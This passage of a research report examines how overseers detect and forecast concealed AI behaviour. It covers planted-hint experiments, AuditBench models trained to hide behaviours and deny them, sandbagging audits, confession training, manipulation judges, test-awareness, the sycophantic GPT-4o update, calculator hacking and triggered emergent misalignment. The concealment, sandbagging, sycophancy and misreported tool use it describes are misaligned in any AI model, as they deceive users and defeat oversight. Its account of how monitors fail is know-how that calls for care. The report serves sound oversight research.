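A model's explanation would be especially valuable if it mentioned an influence that the user couldn't see. Researchers test whether explanations do this by planting a hint in a prompt, checking whether the hint changes the answer, and then reading the model's reasoning or asking it to explain its answer.

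Karvonen and colleagues used two kinds of hint. Some prompts described a personal dispute, asked whether the writer had behaved badly, and included the user's opinion about the answer. Others were multiple-choice questions with a clue to one of the options, such as a professor's view. The researchers asked the models why they had given their answers. For each model and kind of hint, they tested 150 cases in which the hint had changed the answer and 150 in which it had made little or no difference.

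| Who explained the answer | Kind of hint | Blamed the hint when it had changed the answer | Blamed the hint when it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model | User's opinion | 1% | 1% |
| Small Qwen model | Quiz clue | 9% | 1% |
| Large Qwen model | User's opinion | 0% | 0% |
| Large Qwen model | Quiz clue | 38% | 3% |
| Large Qwen model after training | User's opinion | 61% | 31% |
| Large Qwen model after training | Quiz clue | 70% | 29% |

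Before training, the models' explanations almost never acknowledged that they had followed the user's opinion. After training, the large model's explanations did so much more often, but they also cited the opinion as a cause in about 30% of the cases where it had made no real difference. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same conversations, cited the user's opinion as a cause every time, whether or not it had mattered. An outside observer who knows that AI models tend to agree with users can therefore be as uninformative as a model that never mentions the user's influence.

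Asking a more direct question didn't solve the problem. When asked whether removing the user's opinion would change the answer, the small model said yes every time and the large one said no every time. Because each model always gave the same reply, its replies contained no information about the particular answer, even though they sounded like clear admissions or denials.

A model's reasoning can also leave out influences that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues asked the small Qwen model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched on, to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. A reader who trusted the stated reason would have expected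 the model to choose the show wherever it appeared.

A hidden system prompt could likewise change an assistant's answers without appearing in its explanations. Suppose a secret instruction causes one in five of an assistant's recommendations, and the assistant mentions it as rarely as the large Qwen model mentioned quiz clues. If the assistant cites the instruction as the reason for a recommendation, the chance that the instruction caused it rises from 20% to 76%. If it gives other reasons, the chance falls only to 14%, or to 19% at the small model's rates. A customer therefore has reason to take an admission seriously but can learn very little from an explanation that leaves the instruction out.

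The hint experiments don't show how often real assistants would mention a system prompt. A model may treat a deployer's instruction differently from a user's opinion or a clue in a quiz. It might mention an ordinary rule more readily, but a deployer can forbid this, as the researchers did in the sponsored-books experiment. Two Qwen models are also a narrow basis for conclusions about other companies' products. An omission doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything, since the model may have no reliable record of what influenced its answer.

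An honest mention would also help a user who can't see the prompt more than it helped the predictors in these experiments. Those predictors could already see the hint, so the explanation could only help them judge whether it had affected the answer. The user would also learn that the instruction exists. In one case found by Karvonen and colleagues, a model invented a file name because its system prompt told it to reply with "NO other text", which kept it from pointing out that the file was missing. Without that line, it reported the problem. A user who knew about the line could predict when it would cause similar problems.

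The driver who became wary around cyclists had an advantage over chatbot users. The display always included a score for "close to cyclist", so the driver could see that the score stayed near zero when a cyclist was ahead. A chatbot's explanation has no fixed list of possible influences, so if it doesn't mention a sponsor, the user can't tell whether there is no sponsor or the model left one out.

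## How well can overseers predict a model whose behaviour is concealed or conditional?

Overseers who can run many trials can often find a concealed behaviour, but forecasting when and how often it will appear is a separate problem. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench* and measured how often an AI investigator identified those behaviours. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the models, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. When OpenAI forecast how often its new models would misbehave in real use, it usually got the direction of large changes right, but one forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

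In the auditing exercises in this section, researchers trained a hidden behaviour into a model. In the experiments on confessions and sales advice, researchers put a hidden instruction in the system prompt. OpenAI's forecasts are about its ordinary ChatGPT models.

### What overseers have that users lack

An overseer can ask a model the same question thousands of times, compare versions of the model and search logs of real conversations. A developer can also read the system prompt and training data, and inspect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds.

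Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that outside overseers generally cannot see real users' conversations or a model's full written reasoning. Even the developer may not know everything that training taught the model, because nobody can read weights the way they read a system prompt. OpenAI found this in the goblin case. An overseer may also not know which inputs set off a behaviour. If a model flatters only one profession, tests that leave out that profession will not detect the flattery.

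### How an auditing exercise works

Researchers can't tell how good overseers are at finding concealed behaviour in ordinary models, because nobody has a complete list of what there is to find. In an auditing exercise, one team therefore creates the behaviour and another looks for it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise about models that deliberately do badly on tests. Its trial round worked like this:

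1. A "red team" prepared five models. Three were ordinary, and two did worse on some tests than they could have.
2. The red team handed over the models under invented names, with information barriers to keep the investigators from learning which were which.
3. A "blue team" had 40 person-hours to study the models' performance on eight tasks.
4. The blue team gave its verdicts, which the organisers could check against what the red team had done.

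In the final round, the ordinary models had distracting quirks, so the blue team couldn't treat every oddity as a sign of underperformance. Sheshadri and colleagues report that studying outputs alone was not enough to identify the underperforming models in this exercise.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. This early result is encouraging, but it comes from only one model and four teams. People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so later researchers have used AI agents as investigators.

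### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 behaviours. Some of these show up in almost any conversation, and others only in particular situations.

| Hidden behaviour | When it appears |
|---|---|
| Flatters the user | In ordinary conversation |
| Tries to make the user emotionally attached | In ordinary conversation |
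| Becomes much more peppy | As the conversation gets longer |
| Gives only positive feedback | When the user is a researcher at Anthropic |
| Subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests | In discussions of policy |
| Is sceptical of AI regulation | When the user brings up specific legislation |
| Adds hidden messages about AI welfare | When the model believes it is producing training data |

For each behaviour, the researchers trained four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

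The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, followed up on anything suspicious, and then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
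|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts with the start of the model's reply already filled in | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

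In the three best tools, a second AI model wrote the varied inputs. When the investigator had to write its own inputs for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use the techniques. In two thirds of the investigations where the text-continuation tool was available, the investigator never tried it.

Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points. The honesty tool did the most harm because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed these false leads.

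Even good evidence did not always lead to the right answer. Petri's reports described one model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator took this for ordinary flattery and missed the pattern.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged across the tools, it identified 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. It identified 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, and no tool beat ordinary chat there by more than about 2 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which group future models will resemble.

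These success rates may overstate how easy real audits are. An investigation counts as a success if any one of its ten guesses is right, but a real overseer wouldn't know which guess to believe. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none. The researchers warn that behaviours they deliberately trained in may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. On the other hand, a more capable investigator might do better.

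To predict a behaviour, an overseer also needs to know when it occurs. For the model that praises Anthropic's researchers, an overseer who concludes that "it flatters people" will wrongly expect it to flatter everybody else. The investigator rarely discovered this condition by chatting. When it made the model write users' messages, the model often invented users from Anthropic. By following this clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on the versions with the weaker training against confession.

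### Can an overseer just ask?

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to be more honest when an overseer questions it. They used 770 short examples in which the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer had been correct. None of the examples mentioned hidden objectives.

They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret instruction in its system prompt. In one task, it had to arrange travel for conference visitors using only American Airlines flights, although these were far more expensive. They also instructed it to keep this objective confidential. For comparison, they gave the model the same task without the secret objective.

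Before the training, GPT-4.1 denied having a hidden objective every time. Afterwards, it almost always admitted to one when it had one, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives uncovered by questioning with the share of confessions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. The model revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

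This result is much better than that of the hint experiments, where the models' explanations rarely mentioned the hint. But an overseer who can read the system prompt doesn't need a confession to learn what it contains. Confessions would be most valuable for objectives that a model picked up in training, but Li and colleagues did not test these. They note that a model may have learned such an objective without being able to describe it.

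The training also made the model less likely to follow the system prompt when a user's instruction conflicted with it, from 72% of the time to 61%. An overseer who questions the retrained model is therefore questioning a somewhat different system. As an alternative, the researchers left the original model unchanged and had the retrained one answer questions about the original's conversations. This detected hidden objectives almost as well but revealed fewer details.

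An overseer who learns from a confession that a model was instructed to book a particular airline still has to estimate how often the model will manage to do so. The models achieved their hidden objective in 45% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task, and the retrained model confessed to the instruction whether or not it had succeeded.

### Recognising hidden goals from replies alone

An outside auditor may have only conversations as evidence. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied how well people and software can recognise a deployer's hidden goal from conversations. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When instructed to promote the voucher, it used the customer's money worries as a reason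 to take the voucher.

One study collected 619,600 replies from 15 models and tested whether detectors could distinguish sales pitches that exploit a customer's personal situation from other pitches. Small language models trained for this task were right 79% of the time when they saw only the reply and 83% when they also saw the customer's message. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. General-purpose models without special training were right at most 62% of the time.

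It was harder to tell whether a pitch came from a deployer's instruction, because models sometimes push an option without one. Given one pitch of each kind, a detector picked the instructed one about 95% of the time if the deployer hadn't told the assistant to hide its goal. If the deployer had, the detector's accuracy fell to 61% for models whose other replies it had trained on and 53% for new models. Two human annotators who were looking for a hidden goal judged 50 such pitches and got 56% and 66% right, though the lower score could easily be luck. They struggled much as the shoppers had while simply choosing a book.

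Detectors improved from 53% to 84% when their training included examples of hidden goals. An overseer who knows roughly what kind of concealment to expect is much better placed to detect it.

An overseer who reaches a correct verdict about a model still can't be certain of its next reply, because models respond differently to the same instruction. When the system prompt openly stated a goal, Google's Gemini models promoted the deployer's choice in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did so in no more than 2.1%.

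In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured how much it helps AI judges to know what kind of manipulation to look for. They made models produce ten kinds of manipulative answer, including commercial, political and emotional manipulation, and mixed these with an equal number of ordinary answers. The judges then had to flag the manipulative ones. In one condition they had a description of the kind of manipulation, and in the other only a general instruction.

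| Judge | Missed, with a description | False alarms, with a description | Missed, without one | False alarms, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 11% | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | 22% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 66% |

Without a description, o3 missed half of the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the ordinary ones. The newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative answers. Some apparent false alarms may be correct, because an answer can contain a kind of manipulation the researchers hadn't planned. But the researchers made the planned manipulation obvious and confined it to single replies, so real cases are probably harder to spot.

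### Why rare behaviour causes mostly false alarms

Half of the answers in that test were manipulative. If manipulation is rare, as it may be in real use, the same judge becomes much less useful. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are manipulative:

precision = (detection rate × prevalence) / (detection rate × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 replies, of which 100 (1%) are manipulative. GPT-4.1 with a description would catch 88 of the 100, but it would also wrongly flag 990 (10%) of the 9,900 ordinary replies. Of the 1,078 flagged replies, 88 would be manipulative, or about 8%, compared with 90% in the evenly mixed test. Without a description, the share would be about 4%. For half of the flags to be correct with a description, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.9%.

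An overseer can partly get round this by judging assistants instead of single replies. Suppose the same judge checks two shopping assistants, one ordinary and one that manipulates customers in half of its replies. It would flag about 10% of the first assistant's replies and 49% of the second's, and a hundred replies from each would make the difference obvious. But if the second assistant manipulated only one customer in a hundred, the judge would flag 10.8% of its replies, and the overseer would need about 12,000 replies from each assistant for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. The comparison also assumes that the judge raises false alarms equally often for both assistants, which may not be true if they sell different things.

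### When the tested system isn't the one people use

A test can describe a model accurately and still give a bad forecast if people use the model in a different configuration. For example, evaluators may switch off safeguards to see what the model can do. This helps them judge the danger if the safeguards fail, but it doesn't predict how often customers will see the behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll kept OpenAI's safeguards on in their tests because they wanted to predict how the whole product would behave.

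The configuration can also change after the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one ChatGPT model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, and so may changes in what users asked. OpenAI can look up when it edited the prompt, but an outside auditor may see only that a model with the same name answers differently from last month.

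Tests may also be shorter than real tasks. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had paused internal use of a new model for long-running tasks after several incidents. It then built new tests from these failures, and says that better results on them led to safer behaviour in use. It also says tests should match the kinds and lengths of task a model will face.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 could therefore recognise most tests when asked, but this does not show that it did so while taking them. In alignment tests, it explicitly reasoned in 1.2% to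 26.8% of cases that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real use.

An invented example shows how badly this could mislead an overseer. Suppose a model never misbehaves in conversations it classifies as tests, and misbehaves in 10% of all others. If it recognised 98.9% of tests, it would misbehave in about 0.1% of them. If it also misclassified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, it would misbehave in about 9.5% of real conversations. The tests would understate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of more than 80, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

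### The GPT-4o update that passed its checks

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

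Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and asking whether users like a model is a poor way to detect it, since people often enjoy agreement. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

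OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes these changes together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Its staff misjudged what the configuration would do even though they could see all of the changes, so their failure wasn't due to a hidden setting.

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't actively announce it to users. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. Someone who used ChatGPT throughout that week could have encountered the old model, the update, the update with a new prompt and the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o.

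OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the metrics look good. The testers' unease was a useful warning, but nobody could score it as a forecast because the testers didn't state what the model would do or how often.

### Forecasts that OpenAI could check

Williams and colleagues produced forecasts that could be scored. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another AI model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The share of replies showing each kind was the forecast of how often it would occur in real use.

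The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated their method after the model's release. They also applied the method to earlier models whose results they already had. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of prohibited content that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older tests were right 54% of the time.

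The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are thousands of times more common than others, and a forecaster only needs to know which are common. A simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as the previous model, did about as well overall. The simulation beat it for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed substantially, but for only 3 of the other 9.

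The forecast that was too low by a factor of 21 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their method would have revealed it before that model's release. By GPT-5.4 they knew what to look for, but they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2.

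Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real product. The researchers estimate that if the simulation had matched the product perfectly, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed one likely cause but still find it difficult to imitate tools whose results depend on the outside world.

Very rare failures are even harder to predict. If a model fails disastrously once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. To predict which conversations will go wrong, an overseer needs to know the conditions that trigger the failure, even if they can forecast the overall rate perfectly.

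Outsiders can use the same method, though less accurately, with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. The simulation was right about 64% of the time when it used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more often. Its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for misbehaviour related to AI agents, which is uncommon in old chats. All of these results come from OpenAI's research on its own models, and outsiders can't check them against the private data.

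### Did researchers see it coming?

Researchers can also test their understanding of a model by predicting the result of an experiment before they see it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers surveyed experts before publishing and found that the result was highly unexpected.

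The experts' surprise suggests that even people who know what a model was trained on may not foresee how it will behave in other situations. However, one survey is weak evidence of how well experts predict experimental results in general. Researchers are more likely to run such a survey when a result has already surprised them, as this one had. A fair measure would also include experiments that turned out as expected.

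The researchers also produced models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. An overseer who had read about the first experiment would know to look for this kind of misbehaviour, but could still test such a model many times without seeing it.
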